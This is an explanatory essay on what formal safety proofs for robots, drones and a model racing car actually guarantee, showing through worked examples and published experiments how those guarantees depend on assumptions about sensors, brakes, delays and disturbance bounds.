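# What a safety proof licenses once its assumptions are checked

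## What a safety proof states and what it assumes

A safety proof is a mathematical argument, usually checked by a computer, that a model of a system never enters a harmful state. The harmful state might be a robot colliding with a person, or a program overwriting another program's memory. Engineers have produced such proofs for robots, cars, aircraft and software, using methods from a field called formal verification. Unlike a test, a proof covers every situation in the model, including the infinitely many that nobody will ever try.

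That coverage is limited to the model. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues proved collision avoidance for a broad family of robot controllers in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), and they state that verification can show the absence of bugs in a model but cannot show whether the model is realistic. The proof applies to a real robot only if its assumptions about the brakes, sensors, computing delays, state of the floor and people nearby are true. These assumptions can be false in the world, and nobody can check them by rereading the proof.

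### The form of the theorem

Most safety theorems have roughly the same shape:

The model stays in the safe set for every allowed starting state and for all disturbances and sensor errors within their bounds.

The safe set is the set of states that the system must never leave. The model includes a plant model, which gives the equations for how the machine moves in response to commands ("plant" is the control engineer's word for the thing under control). It also includes a disturbance bound, which is the largest outside push or modelling error the proof allows for, and a sensor model, which relates the true state of the world to what the sensors report. The specification is the precise statement of the property, with all the numbers filled in.

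A theorem of this form describes a closed-loop property, which concerns how the controller, machine and surroundings act on one another over time. "At this range reading, the controller commands the brakes" is an open-loop property. It describes one run of the controller and doesn't cover how the machine then moves. A controller can have any number of good open-loop properties and the machine may still hit the wall, for instance because the controller commands the brakes at the specified reading, but the machine is by then too close to stop.

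One way to prove such a theorem is to compute every state the model can reach under the bounds and check that none is unsafe. Computing the exact set is often infeasible, so tools compute a larger set that encloses it, as *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does the exact set.

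Another way goes through logic. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022), in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, write the theorem for an automated car as

`init → [(env; aux; ctrl; plant)*] guarantee`

The claim to be proved is that if the starting conditions hold, the guarantee holds after any number of rounds. In each round, the surroundings act, the ordinary driving software requests an acceleration, the safety controller accepts or overrides the request, and the car moves. Nobody can check an unlimited number of rounds one by one, so the person doing the proof looks for an invariant, a condition that is true at the start, stays true through any single round, and implies the guarantee.

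### A robot and a wall

A robot drives at 2 m/s straight towards a wall. A sensor measures the distance, and the controller applies the brakes when the reading falls to 0.8 m. Three assumptions describe the machine: the reading is wrong by at most 0.1 m, the brakes take effect at most 0.1 s after the reading reaches 0.8 m, and they slow the robot at a rate of at least 4 m/s².

With each at its worst, the true distance is only 0.7 m when the sensor reports 0.8 m. The robot travels 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 m before the brakes take effect. Stopping from a speed v with braking b then takes v²/2b, which is 4/8 = 0.5 m. The robot therefore needs the full 0.7 m and stops just at the wall. A sensible designer would add a margin.

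The invariant is that the robot always has at least its braking distance in front of it. This holds while the reading is above 0.8 m, because the true distance is then above 0.7 m and the robot needs 0.5 m. The robot travels at most 0.2 m during the delay, which still leaves 0.5 m. Once the brakes are on, the braking distance shrinks at least as fast as the distance to the wall. A robot that always has its braking distance in front of it never goes through the wall. The argument is short enough to check by hand, and no discovery about real robots could make it wrong.

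If one assumption fails while the other two are at their limits, the speed v at the wall follows from v² = 2² − 2 × braking × distance left.

| What is different | Distance left when the brakes take effect | Distance needed | Speed at the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 0 |
| Braking is 2 m/s² | 0.5 m | 1.0 m | about 1.4 m/s |
| Sensor error is 0.3 m | 0.3 m | 0.5 m | about 1.3 m/s |
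| Delay is 0.2 s | 0.3 m | 0.5 m | about 1.3 m/s |

In the last three rows, the robot hits the wall at well over half its original speed. The proof is still valid, because it covers only robots whose brakes, sensor and delay all lie within the bounds, and the robots in these rows don't meet that condition.

Violating an assumption does not always cause a crash, because slack in one place can make up for a shortfall in another. If the sensor happens to be exact, the robot starts with 0.8 m, and a delay of 0.15 s, 50% longer than the proof allows, still leaves it the 0.5 m it needs. The robot is then safe for reasons the proof did not cover, perhaps only luck.

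Three numbers are also not the whole list. The speed is 2 m/s, the robot drives in a straight line, and above all the wall stays put. Mitsch and colleagues prove a version in which obstacles may move at any speed up to V. For a robot that is not accelerating, with delay ε and position error Δ, their condition for carrying on is a measured distance greater than

v²/2b + V·v/b + ε(v + V) + Δ

With V = 0 this gives 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8 m, the threshold in the example. For an obstacle that can approach at 1 m/s it gives 1.4 m. The guarantee also changes when obstacles can move. The proof then establishes what is called passive safety, which means that no contact occurs while the robot is moving, though somebody may still walk into it once it has stopped. Proving that the robot also leaves others enough room to stop requires further assumptions about how hard an obstacle can brake and how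 fast it reacts.

### Abstract and operational guarantees

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give the relation between proof and world a formal statement. They distinguish an abstract guarantee Ĝ, a property of a model m and of the material x that went into the design (training data, calibration logs), from an operational guarantee G, a claim that somebody could refute about a real system w in a real environment e. An assumption A is a condition on all four together. Then

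(m, x satisfy Ĝ) and (w, e, m, x satisfy A) ⇒ (w, e satisfy G)

For the robot, m is the braking equations, and x might be the log that the figure of 0.1 metres came from. The real system w is one particular robot, with its brake pads in their current state of wear, and e is the floor on the day it runs. A proof establishes the first bracket but not the second.

Li and colleagues call an assumption a necessary condition for a guarantee to hold, but their formula uses it as a sufficient one, so when an assumption fails, the formula doesn't imply either that G holds or that it fails. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) provide some evidence on how often a system stays safe anyway. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, they simulated two verified systems with neural-network controllers, a toy car that has to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps and an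 underwater vehicle that has to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline. Among runs that broke the assumptions, 18% ended safely for the car and 6% for the underwater vehicle. The figures are low partly because the team wanted assumptions whose failure would predict an accident. With a proof that had generous margins, more of these runs would presumably end safely.

An overly convenient assumption can also allow a faulty controller to be proved safe. Selvaraj and colleagues took a braking controller with a real fault and proved it safe in a model that required any obstacle to be at least a braking distance ahead of the car. This seems reasonable, since no controller can avoid an obstacle that appears right in front of the car. Suppose the car starts at rest 1 m from an obstacle and accelerates at 1.8 m/s² for one second. It is then 0.1 m from the obstacle and moving at 1.8 m/s, and would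 need 0.54 m to stop with the assumed braking of 3 m/s². But the requirement applies again in every round, so the obstacle in the model must now be further away than 0.1 m, and the proof succeeds despite the fault. Whether the assumption about obstacles holds therefore depends on how the controller drives. To fix this, they also require a proof that the obstacle can stay where it was wherever the invariant holds. In another of their models, the assumptions about the ordinary driving software were so strict that the safety controller never had to intervene, so the proof would have succeeded whatever that controller did.

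Safety proofs often rely on strong assumptions because these reduce the computation needed. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, verified a simple cruise-control program with a tool that explores every combination of inputs. With no assumptions about the driver, this took 949 states and about 20 minutes. When they assumed that the driver never accelerates in unsafe conditions and never accelerates and brakes at once, it took 355 states and under five minutes. They then changed the program so that it could no longer override the driver. The property they had verified was now false in general, because a driver who keeps accelerating stops the car from ever braking, but it could still be proved under the same assumptions. In a simulated motorway, they violated those assumptions by accelerating when it was unsafe, and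 the car crashed.

### What published proofs assume

Li and colleagues built their definitions for a survey, the broadest so far, of the assumptions and guarantees stated in papers on cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software. They collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, of which 43 were on verification, 36 on control and 25 on checking systems while they run. From these they extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees.

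The team coded the papers in three stages. They first marked passages that stated a guarantee, a condition for it, or what happens if the condition fails, looking for phrases such as "provided that" and "subject to" as well as the word "assume". They discarded conditions that nobody could refute, such as the environment behaving "reasonably". They then gave each assumption one or more of 14 tags, refining the tags until new passages fitted them easily, and finally grouped the tags into four categories. Two coders worked on a sample of 10–20%, and the team settled disagreements by discussion. Because one assumption can have several tags, the shares below are percentages of 637 tags.

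Modelling assumptions, which cover how the system is simplified and whether the simplification is faithful, make up 53.8% of the total. Constraints on the outside world account for 19.0%, physical conditions such as brakes, timing and starting states for 18.7%, and sensing and perception for 8.5%. Assumptions about neural networks are rare. They belong to the modelling category, where the tags for abstraction and model validity take up 35.5% and 14.3% of the total, leaving about 4% for the two neural-network tags combined. Authors mostly treat a network as another smooth function and state nothing specific about it.

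Perception assumptions appear less often alongside safety guarantees than alongside guarantees of performance or feasibility. This is striking because safety is the most common kind of guarantee in the corpus, and in the wall example an extra 0.2 m of sensor error was enough for a collision. Any controller that acts on measurements depends on a sensor model, even if it is only the tacit assumption that the measurements are exact. The low count is therefore more likely to reflect papers that leave the assumption unstated than papers that don't need it.

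The coding was manual, and Li and colleagues warn that the broad "abstraction" tag may include assumptions that belonged under sensing, perception or neural networks, which would make the shares for those categories too low. They also left out research on human interaction, scheduling and security, which partly explains why they found few assumptions about people and timing. The survey also covers papers, not deployed systems, and an engineer may have tested a sensor thoroughly but had no room to report it. The survey is good evidence that readers of a published proof often cannot tell what the sensors have to do, but much weaker evidence that nobody knows this.

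To address these gaps, they recommend that authors say whether a guarantee depends on where the system starts, give the conditions on sensing, and show how the result changes as those conditions loosen. They also recommend reporting basic figures for any neural network, such as how much its output can change for a given change of input, and stating confidence in the data separately from the risk that remains in operation.

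### What can stand behind an assumption

An assumption audit lists a proof's assumptions and checks the evidence that each one holds where the system is in use. That evidence may be a proof given elsewhere, a measurement, monitoring by a device during use, or only the author's assertion.

The tidiest way to support an assumption is to prove it separately. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, assume-guarantee reasoning. An engineer writes down what each component needs from its inputs and what it delivers, and two components fit together if one delivers what the other needs. For example, a timing analysis might prove that the robot's software always responds within 0.1 s, and the collision proof could then take that bound as given. Mitsch and colleagues mention a similar pairing.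 Their proof covers the avoidance algorithm and the robot's motion, and other researchers had already proved that a C program implements the algorithm's specification. But the timing proof has assumptions too, about the processor for instance, so some assumptions must eventually be supported by something other than a proof.

Checking an assumption usually ends in measurement. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) states that a safety result carries over from model to machine exactly when, at every time step and in every test case, the outputs that the model can produce include all those that the machine can produce. An engineer has only a finite number of recordings of the machine, so they can check this condition for those recordings but cannot prove it in general. In *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, Tang and Althoff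 (2024) did this for two robots whose tasks involve touching things, adding to a simple linear model the uncertainty it needed to enclose their recordings. If the owner of the wall robot records 200 stops and the weakest deceleration is 4.3 m/s², the recordings are decent support for the assumed 4 m/s² on that floor with those tyres, but almost none for the same floor when wet.

Peper and colleagues deal with the change of floor directly. They verify a model built from data in one environment, which gives a bound β on the probability of an unsafe run. They then collect data in the new environment and estimate the probability, 1 − γ, that the model still covers the system there. They can then claim with confidence 1 − γ that the system is safe there with probability at least 1 − β. A small β therefore gives little assurance if γ is large. They have so far tested the method on a synthetic task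 and a simulated car, where it reliably distinguished familiar conditions from altered ones.

A runtime monitor checks an assumption during operation. Mitsch and colleagues derive theirs from the verified model by a further proof. It compares each new set of readings with the previous one and triggers a fail-safe action, such as stopping, if the model cannot account for the change. How much a monitor helps depends on the assumption. If the wall robot's brakes give only 2 m/s², a monitor detects this only after braking starts, when the robot has 0.5 m left, needs 1.0 m to stop and has no stronger action available. To detect the fault in time, it would have to test the brakes earlier in the drive. If a sensor always reads 0.3 m too long, a monitor cannot detect the error without a second sensor, because the readings still fall by 0.2 m every 0.1 s, as the model predicts. The monitor that Ferrando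 and colleagues built logged the unsafe acceleration as it happened, which could help explain a crash but would not prevent one. They recommend that a deployed system hand over to a human or a fail-safe at that point.

Ruchkin and colleagues make their monitors output a probability that each assumption holds, then multiply the probabilities together. The product scored 0.78 for the car and 0.82 for the underwater vehicle at predicting whether a run would stay safe, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is useful, but hardly accurate enough to rely on for protecting a person from a robot. They suggest using the combined probability as an early warning and making the final decision about safety by some other means.

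The last kind of assumption is one that somebody has merely asserted. In the wall example, nothing so far supports the claim that no one will push a trolley into the robot's path, though it may be true. Stating such an assumption is still useful because it shows the next engineer what to check. Mitsch and colleagues leave their bounds, including V, as symbols, so anyone who uses the theorem has to supply a number and can be asked where it came from. If the author never wrote an assumption down, nobody is prompted to check it, and the survey suggests that many unwritten assumptions concern what the machine can see.

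## Drones and safety filters: how large a disturbance was assumed

A quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, is light enough for the wind to push it about, so a proof that it stays clear of obstacles has to assume a limit on how hard the wind can push. This limit is called the disturbance bound, and the designer has to choose a number for it. Engineers often obtain such a proof with a safety filter, a component that overrides a controller's command when the command would take the drone out of the safe set. The controller can be anything, including an unverified neural network, because the proof covers only the filter and the drone's motion.

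### How a filter works

The online tutorial *Control Barrier Functions* takes the case of a drone that must not fly into a net. Let h be the margin to the edge of the safe set, here the distance to the net in metres. A filter that only forbade forward motion at the net would act too late, since a drone cannot stop at once. The filter therefore makes the drone slow down on the way, by requiring

dh/dt ≥ −αh

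The designer chooses a rate α, in units of 1/s, and the margin h may shrink no faster than αh. A drone flying straight at the net can therefore fly no faster than αh. With α = 2 per second, it may fly at up to 2 m/s when it is 1 m away and 0.2 m/s at 10 cm, and it must have stopped when it reaches the net. A function h is a control barrier function if, everywhere in the safe set, some available command keeps h from shrinking faster than this limit.

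Many times a second, the filter reads the drone's state and computes h and how fast the controller's command would change h. If the command meets the condition, the filter passes it on. Otherwise, it substitutes the nearest command that does. At worst, the margin h then decays as h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

In July 2026 the trade site DroneXL (2026) reported on a filter of this kind from the University of Houston, which monitors a drone's tilt and position. The team deliberately gave the drone flight paths that led out of the safe zone, and the filter corrected every one. DroneXL described the result as a proof that the drone can never leave its safe limits, but noted that the test rig allowed motion along only a couple of axes. The guarantee holds only while disturbances stay within the assumed bound.

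### When the push exceeds the bound

Suppose the wind pushes the drone towards the net at up to δ metres per second, and the model leaves this out. The filter still holds the commanded velocity to its condition, but the true margin obeys only

dh/dt ≥ −αh − δ

The right-hand side is zero at h = −δ/α, so the margin cannot fall below that value. With α = 2 per second and δ = 0.3 m/s, the drone can drift up to 0.15 m beyond the edge. At that point the filter commands a retreat at 0.3 m/s, which cancels the wind.

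A designer who suspects some wind can build in a margin by requiring dh/dt ≥ −αh + 0.2. The unmodelled part of the push is then 0.1 m/s, and the drone crosses the edge by at most 0.05 m. In still air, though, it stops 0.1 m short of the edge.

This is fairly reassuring, since a small error in the bound causes only a small violation. But the derivation has assumptions of its own.

The proof assumes that the drone reaches the commanded velocity at once, which requires strong enough actuators. With α = 2, a drone 1 m from the net has to brake at α²h, or 4 m/s², to follow the speed limit αh. Raising α to 10 would cut the excursion from 15 cm to 3 cm, but the drone would have to brake at 100 m/s². The simulated drone in *Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Quadrotor Safety under Body-Rate Limits* (2026) can accelerate at 22 m/s² at most, needs part of that to stay in the air, and must tilt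 before it can push sideways. A model fitted to 108 responses gives a lag of 0.047 s before the drone tilts at up to 3.05 radians per second, so a tilt of 45° takes about 0.3 s. At 2 m/s the drone covers 0.6 m in that time.

The derivation also assumes accurate state estimates. If the sensors overestimate the distance to the net by 0.1 m, the drone can go another 0.1 m past the edge, whatever the value of α.

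Updates also have to be fast. A drone 1 m from the net that holds a 2 m/s command toward it for one second ends up 1 m past it. Grover, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge*, report that controllers which generate movements by repeatedly refining random noise often manage only one or two updates a second on a robot's own computer. A filter that runs separately from the controller can update much faster. The one in *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) ran 250 times a second on the drone's own computer.

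### The disturbance as an opponent

Finding a suitable h by hand is hard for a machine with limited thrust. Reachability analysis computes one by treating safety as a game between the controller and an opponent that can choose any disturbance within the bound. The controller maximizes the smallest margin that ever occurs, and the opponent minimizes it. The value V of a state is the smallest margin that results when both play optimally. The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest set that the controller can keep the machine in despite any allowed disturbance. The filter permits any command while V is positive and applies the controller's optimal command when V reaches zero.

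A drone descending at 2 m/s can slow at 5 m/s² under full thrust in still air. In the worst case, a disturbance constantly pushes it down with the maximum acceleration D, and the drone needs a height of 2²/(2(5 − D)) to stop. That is 0.57 m for D = 1.5 m/s² and 1 m for D = 3 m/s². If the designer assumed 1.5 and the real push is 3, a drone at the edge of its computed safe set hits the floor at about 1.3 m/s. When the controller acts on acceleration, a wrong bound can cause an error of much more than a few centimetres.

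### Revising the bound in flight

Many disturbance bounds start as a designer's judgement. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) assume the bound is known in advance in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, though they note it could be estimated from data. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) started with a guess that the drone then corrected in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*.

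Their model covers only vertical flight. The drone's acceleration is the sum of thrust, gravity and a term d for everything the model leaves out. They found the thrust coefficients by standing the drone on a scale and running the motors. In flight, they subtracted the predicted acceleration from the measured one and fitted the differences with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function from noisy samples, along with the uncertainty at each point. They used the 95% interval for d at each height and speed as the bound, then recomputed the safe set from these bounds.

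The 95% applies to each state separately. The probability that the bound holds at every state at once is lower, and the method does not compute it. But their theorem only requires the bound to hold along one whole contour of V, meaning all the states where V has a given value. A drone leaving the safe set must cross every contour between it and the edge, and it cannot cross one where the bound holds throughout. Computing the probability for a whole contour was practical for only about 25 sample points, so in flight they used a weaker check that covered only the drone's current state. The filter took over whenever the latest measurements made it too unlikely that the bound held there.

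Three experiments took place in a room with a floor at 0 m and a ceiling at 2.8 m, where a motion-capture system measured the drone's position.

In the first, the bound was fixed at ±1.5 m/s² and the learning controller started with all its weights at zero, so the drone went into free fall. At the edge of the safe set the filter commanded full thrust, and the drone came to a hover just above the floor. The filter kept intervening for a while, which slowed the controller's learning because it learned little while the filter was in control. After about 40 s the controller managed to make the drone climb. The drone never crashed, and by 60 s it was roughly following its target, which alternated between heights of 1.5 m and 0.1 m.

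In the second experiment, the drone revised its disturbance bound during flight. After 10 s of data, it computed a new safe set, which turned out to be too large. The measured disturbances soon came close to the edge of the new bound, and the local check repeatedly kept the drone away from the floor. A third set, computed from 20 s of data, was between the first two in size, and the drone could follow its target again without further interventions from the local check.

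For the third experiment, they used a lighter drone and a bound of ±2 m/s², which amply covered the model's error in normal flight. At 45 s they switched on a fan on the floor. It blew mostly sideways, but the drone used some of its thrust to stay upright and in place, which appeared as an unmodelled vertical force. Without the local check, the drone hit the floor repeatedly. With it, the drone detected the mismatch and stayed out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight.

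The comparison is clear, but it seems to rest on one flight in each condition. The theorem also assumes that d depends only on the drone's state, so it doesn't cover the success with the fan, which changed d mid-flight. The fan's effect grew gradually as the drone descended, which gave the check much more time than a sudden gust just above the floor would have.

More recent methods replace the Gaussian process with a neural network. In *Neural Barriers* (2026), a 38-gram drone flies among obstacles while fans blow at 7.62 m/s. Its network trains beforehand on two flights of 150 s and continues to learn from the last minute of data. The method calibrates the result on a separate buffer of only the last second of data, updating ten times a second. The short buffer lets the filter react quickly, but it does not yet include a gust that is just beginning. Conformal prediction, a common way of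 calibrating such bounds, assumes that old and new data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Nath and colleagues raise the related objection that data from a machine under feedback control often break this assumption.

### How many real flights

The most informative failure count comes from *"Provably Safe" in the Wild* (Ho, Shih and colleagues, 2020), which tested a barrier-function filter outdoors on a quadrotor that estimated its own position with cameras. The quadrotor failed to stay safe in 4 of 16 field tests, mainly because of sudden errors in the position estimate, outside disturbances that the model didn't account for, and a delay between commanded and actual acceleration. Each of these violates an assumption of the derivation above. With only 16 tests, the underlying failure rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 52%.

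Results from hardware tests in 2025 and 2026 look better, but the tests are small and mostly indoors. *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* reports three flights among nine obstacles, in which the filter steered the drone around those in its way. A filter that failed one time in four, as in the outdoor tests, would still complete three flights without a failure 42% of the time. Nath and colleagues ran a wheeled robot on two routes, and it stayed inside the computed set on both. *From Space to Time* (2025) compares two filters on a real drone over five trajectories, but with simulated wind. The team computed the wind from a formula and added it to the measured velocities, so it could not differ from the model in ways they had not anticipated.

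Motion-capture cameras also supplied the drone's position in the indoor flights, at 240 readings a second in the test with nine obstacles. The assumption about state estimates therefore held in the laboratory, but this gives a buyer who wants to fly outdoors very little evidence that it will hold there.

### Guarantees from simulated runs

Some teams bound the probability of a violation instead of trying to cover every disturbance. If 459 independent random runs all stay safe, then with 99% confidence the true probability of a violation is at most 1%, because 0.99^459 is just under 0.01. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) use a sequential test with the same two percentages in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*. They train a neural network in simulation and test it on random starting states and disturbances. They add failed runs to the training set and enlarge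 the region of starting states after a success.

Their networks passed, but four standard reinforcement-learning methods violated the constraints in 2.6% to 54% of scenarios. The final region was 6.14 times as large as a mathematically certified one for a cart balancing a pole, and 224 times as large for a drone. Because these are volumes in four and twelve dimensions respectively, both ratios amount to about 57% more room along each axis.

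The 1% refers to the simulated scenarios. For the more robust of the two networks, the disturbances were random errors of 5% in the sensor readings and 1% in the commands. Both networks also coped when the team turned a powerful fan on the real machines. This is encouraging, but the simulated disturbances did not include a fan, so the result is separate from the statistical guarantee. The team does not report how many real flights it made, so we cannot calculate a failure rate to compare with the simulated 1%. Another reason for caution is that networks from the first stage of training had passed the same kind of test on a smaller region, yet neither could complete the drone's course in a more detailed simulator.

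For comparison, the experiments also included a controller with a mathematical certificate. It handled the fan on the cart but failed on the drone. The certificate came from a linear model that left out all disturbances and modelling errors, so its disturbance bound was effectively zero.

Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, also assume no wind or any other push. Their work is intended for regulators who have to certify a finished neural-network controller. For each of 45 simulated systems (20 pendulums, 20 carts with poles and 5 simple aircraft), they found a forward-invariant set, which is a set of states that the modeled system never leaves once inside. A verification tool checks that from every state in the set, the system is still in the set one time step later. A push that moves the system out of the set would break this invariant.

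They also relax the guarantee between samples. The proof covers only the instants when the controller samples the state, so the system might leave the set and return between two samples. Their full condition therefore enlarges the set by the largest possible error between samples and requires the enlarged set to contain no unsafe state. They then drop the enlargement, arguing that this error is often negligible when the sampling period is short enough. That is usually reasonable, but it replaces a proof with an estimate, even though a bound on the error is often easy to calculate. A machine that moves at no more than 2 m/s and samples every 0.02 s is never more than 4 cm from its last sampled position, so a designer could enlarge the set by 4 cm.

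Sampling has a different weakness in that it usually misses rare failures. Nath and colleagues simulated a drone passing an obstacle a million times and found seven collisions. A test with 459 runs would pass that controller more than 99% of the time. The pass would be correct under a 1% limit, since seven in a million is far lower, but 1% is a high failure rate for a machine that flies near people. The set of reachable states they computed overlapped the obstacle, which revealed the danger at once. However, such sets are larger than the true ones, so an overlap may come from a loose calculation rather than a real danger. For one network with 756 neurons, the computed set grew without limit while the simulated paths stayed close together.

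### What a wide bound costs

A designer could avoid most of these failures by assuming a very large disturbance, but the drone might then be unable to do its job. With a bound of 4 m/s², the descending drone in the example needs 2 m of height to stop from 2 m/s, so it could not descend at that speed in most of a room 2.8 m high. With a bound of 5 m/s², no height would be enough for it to stop.

Barrier functions have the same problem in narrow spaces. Suppose a drone flies between two walls and its filter allows for a wind of m metres per second towards either one. A command can satisfy the barrier conditions for both walls only if the gap between them, minus the drone's width, is at least 2m/α. With α = 2 per second, an allowance of 0.3 m/s requires 0.3 m of free space, and an allowance of 2 m/s requires 2 m. With less space, the filter has no permissible command, so h is no longer a control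 barrier function and the proof does not apply.

Proved sets can also be too small to be useful, even without wind. For the five simple aircraft, the sets Song and colleagues found had at most 0.025% of the volume experts had asked for, and the guarantee covers only flights that start inside them.

*Self-Supervised Online Learning for Safety-Critical Control using Stereo Vision (2022)* shows the trade-off on a four-legged robot that had to stay on one side of a line. With an ordinary barrier function, the robot crossed the line because of errors in its stereo cameras. A robust version with a wide allowance for error kept it safe but made it overly cautious. A third version estimated the camera error during operation and kept the robot safe with a smaller margin.

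## A model racing car verified with an ideal laser scanner

The indoor drones got their position from motion-capture cameras in the room. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) verified a one-tenth-scale racing car that steers along a hallway using only its own laser scanner. They then ran the physical car 240 times, so the proof can be compared with how the car drove.

The scanner, a LiDAR, sends out laser rays and measures how far each one travels before it hits something. A full scan has 1,081 rays. Ten times a second, a neural network takes some of these distances as input and outputs a steering angle of up to 15 degrees either way. The team trained 12 networks in simulation using reinforcement learning, which rewarded every step without a crash and penalized sharp steering. They trained six with the DDPG algorithm and six with TD3, a more stable refinement of DDPG.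 Each network had two layers of 64 or 128 neurons and used 21 rays.

### What the proof covers

The car starts anywhere in a 20 cm range in the middle of the hallway and drives for 7 seconds, long enough to take a right-angled turn and get about halfway along the next stretch. The theorem is that the car never comes within 0.3 m of either wall. To prove this closed-loop property, a tool called Verisig combines the network with equations for the car and the scanner, then computes a set that encloses every position the car can reach.

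Published proofs rarely state what they need from the sensors, but this one does, which makes an assumption audit possible.

| Assumption | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The car follows a simple steering model and never slips sideways | The team saw no significant loss of accuracy at these speeds |
| The throttle is constant, with a top speed of about 2.4 m/s | The experimenters controlled it |
| The hallway has known dimensions and right-angled turns | The real hallway had the same dimensions |
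| Every ray returns the true distance, up to a range of 5 m | Over 90% of rays that were not reflected came within 5 cm of the prediction |

The team left out slip because most verification tools cannot handle the inverse tangent in its formula. They then checked that the omission did little harm, as one should with an assumption made for convenience.

The scanner model uses only geometry. A ray at an angle φ from the perpendicular to a wall d metres away travels d/cos φ metres to reach it. If the wall is 0.6 m away, a ray at 80° travels 3.46 m and a ray at 81° travels 3.84 m, so one degree of uncertainty about the car's heading produces 38 cm of uncertainty in the reading. Near a corner, a ray may hit either of two walls, and the tool has to follow each case separately, so the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

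Verisig could therefore handle only about 40 of the 1,081 rays. The team divided the starting range into strips 0.5 cm wide, or narrower if the proof failed. Verisig could handle only one of the 41-ray networks, and even then the runs for 2 of the 100 strips had not finished after 24 hours. It could not verify either of the 61-ray networks. Even with 21 rays, one of the smaller networks took over an hour per strip, or about 115 hours of computing in all.

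### The real runs

The real hallway contained reflective surfaces. When a surface deflects a ray, the scanner reports no obstacle in that direction. A wall 1 m away can then look like 5 m of open space, and the network may steer towards it. At top speed the car covers 24 cm before the next scan.

Each of the 12 controllers made ten runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten with them uncovered. In the covered hallway, 109 of 120 runs were safe, and the team attributes even those crashes to scanner faults. In the uncovered hallway, only 76 of 120 were safe. Two verified controllers, DDPG 64×64 numbers 1 and 2, dropped from 9 safe runs out of 10 each to 0 and 2 when the surfaces were uncovered. Their proofs were still valid, but they relied on an assumption about the rays that was false in the uncovered hallway.

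These figures may slightly overstate how often the verified property held. The team counted a run as safe if the car did not hit a wall, but the verified property requires a clearance of at least 0.3 m. A car that passed 10 cm from a wall would violate that property and still count as safe.

In the covered hallway, the controllers that Verisig had verified drove about as safely as those it had failed to verify. A tally from the paper's tables gives 64 safe runs out of 70 (91%) for the verified controllers and 45 out of 50 (90%) for the others. Ivanov and colleagues nevertheless conclude from these runs that verification is "strongly correlated" with safe performance, pointing out that about 90% of the runs were safe and that the failures were spread evenly across the networks.

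The tally also differs between versions of the study. When Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) revised *Case Study* for a conference, the number of verified controllers rose from 7 to 10. The uncovered total of safe runs fell from 76 to 72 because one controller, TD3 128×128 number 2, dropped from 9 to 5.

| Safe runs | 2019 preprint | 2020 published version |
|---|---|---|
| Covered, verified controllers | 64 of 70 | 90 of 100 |
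| Covered, other controllers | 45 of 50 | 19 of 20 |
| Uncovered, verified controllers | 47 of 70 | 64 of 100 |
| Uncovered, other controllers | 29 of 50 | 8 of 20 |

The training algorithm explains most of why verified controllers seem to do better in the uncovered hallway, in both the preprint and the published version. In the published table, Verisig verified all six TD3 controllers, and five of them made 9 safe runs out of 10. Among the DDPG controllers in that table, the verified ones were safe in 14 of 40 runs and the unverified ones in 8 of 20. In the preprint, the verified DDPG controllers did much worse than the unverified ones, with 2 safe runs out of 20 compared with 20 out of 40.

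We can also infer little about a controller from a missing proof, which means that the tool timed out or crashed. Three controllers gained a proof between the two versions while their driving records stayed the same. The covered runs are decent evidence that the scanner model is accurate when nothing reflects, but not that a verified controller is safer than an unverified one. With ten runs per controller, only a large difference would have shown up.

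The strip width may be more informative than the verdict. The team had to use narrower strips when small changes in the starting position led to very different paths, so a network that needs them is probably sensitive to its inputs. In the published version, networks verified with 0.5 cm strips were safe in 52 of 70 uncovered runs, and those that needed 0.2 cm strips were safe in 12 of 30. But six of the seven networks verified with 0.5 cm strips were trained with TD3, so this comparison cannot separate the two explanations either.

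### A sensor model learned from real scans

The team reproduced the crashes in simulation by deleting five random rays around the turn. Four networks then drove safely in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs, compared with 0, 4, 9 and 9 out of 10 real runs. However, the team could not train a network that withstood the missing rays.

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*. They kept the ideal scanner model and added a neural network that predicts, from the car's position and the ideal scan, which rays will fail to return. The combined model sets those rays to the maximum range. They also trained a second network, a "denoiser", to turn a faulty scan into a nearly ideal one so that they could keep an old controller. Then they verified the whole chain for a similar starting range and turn.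 Verisig had to check 8,236 pieces, which took three hours each on average and would take 2.8 years if run one at a time.

This is the right kind of reply because it replaces a false assumption with one based on measurements. It is less clear how close the new assumption is to the truth. The team trained on all 115 recorded runs, leaving none for testing. The recordings did not include the car's true position, so the team estimated it using the old car and scanner models. Even on its own training data, the noise model used in the proof got every ray right in only 87% of scans. It also overestimated the worst controller, which crashed in all ten real runs in the uncovered hallway but completed 29% of simulated ones.

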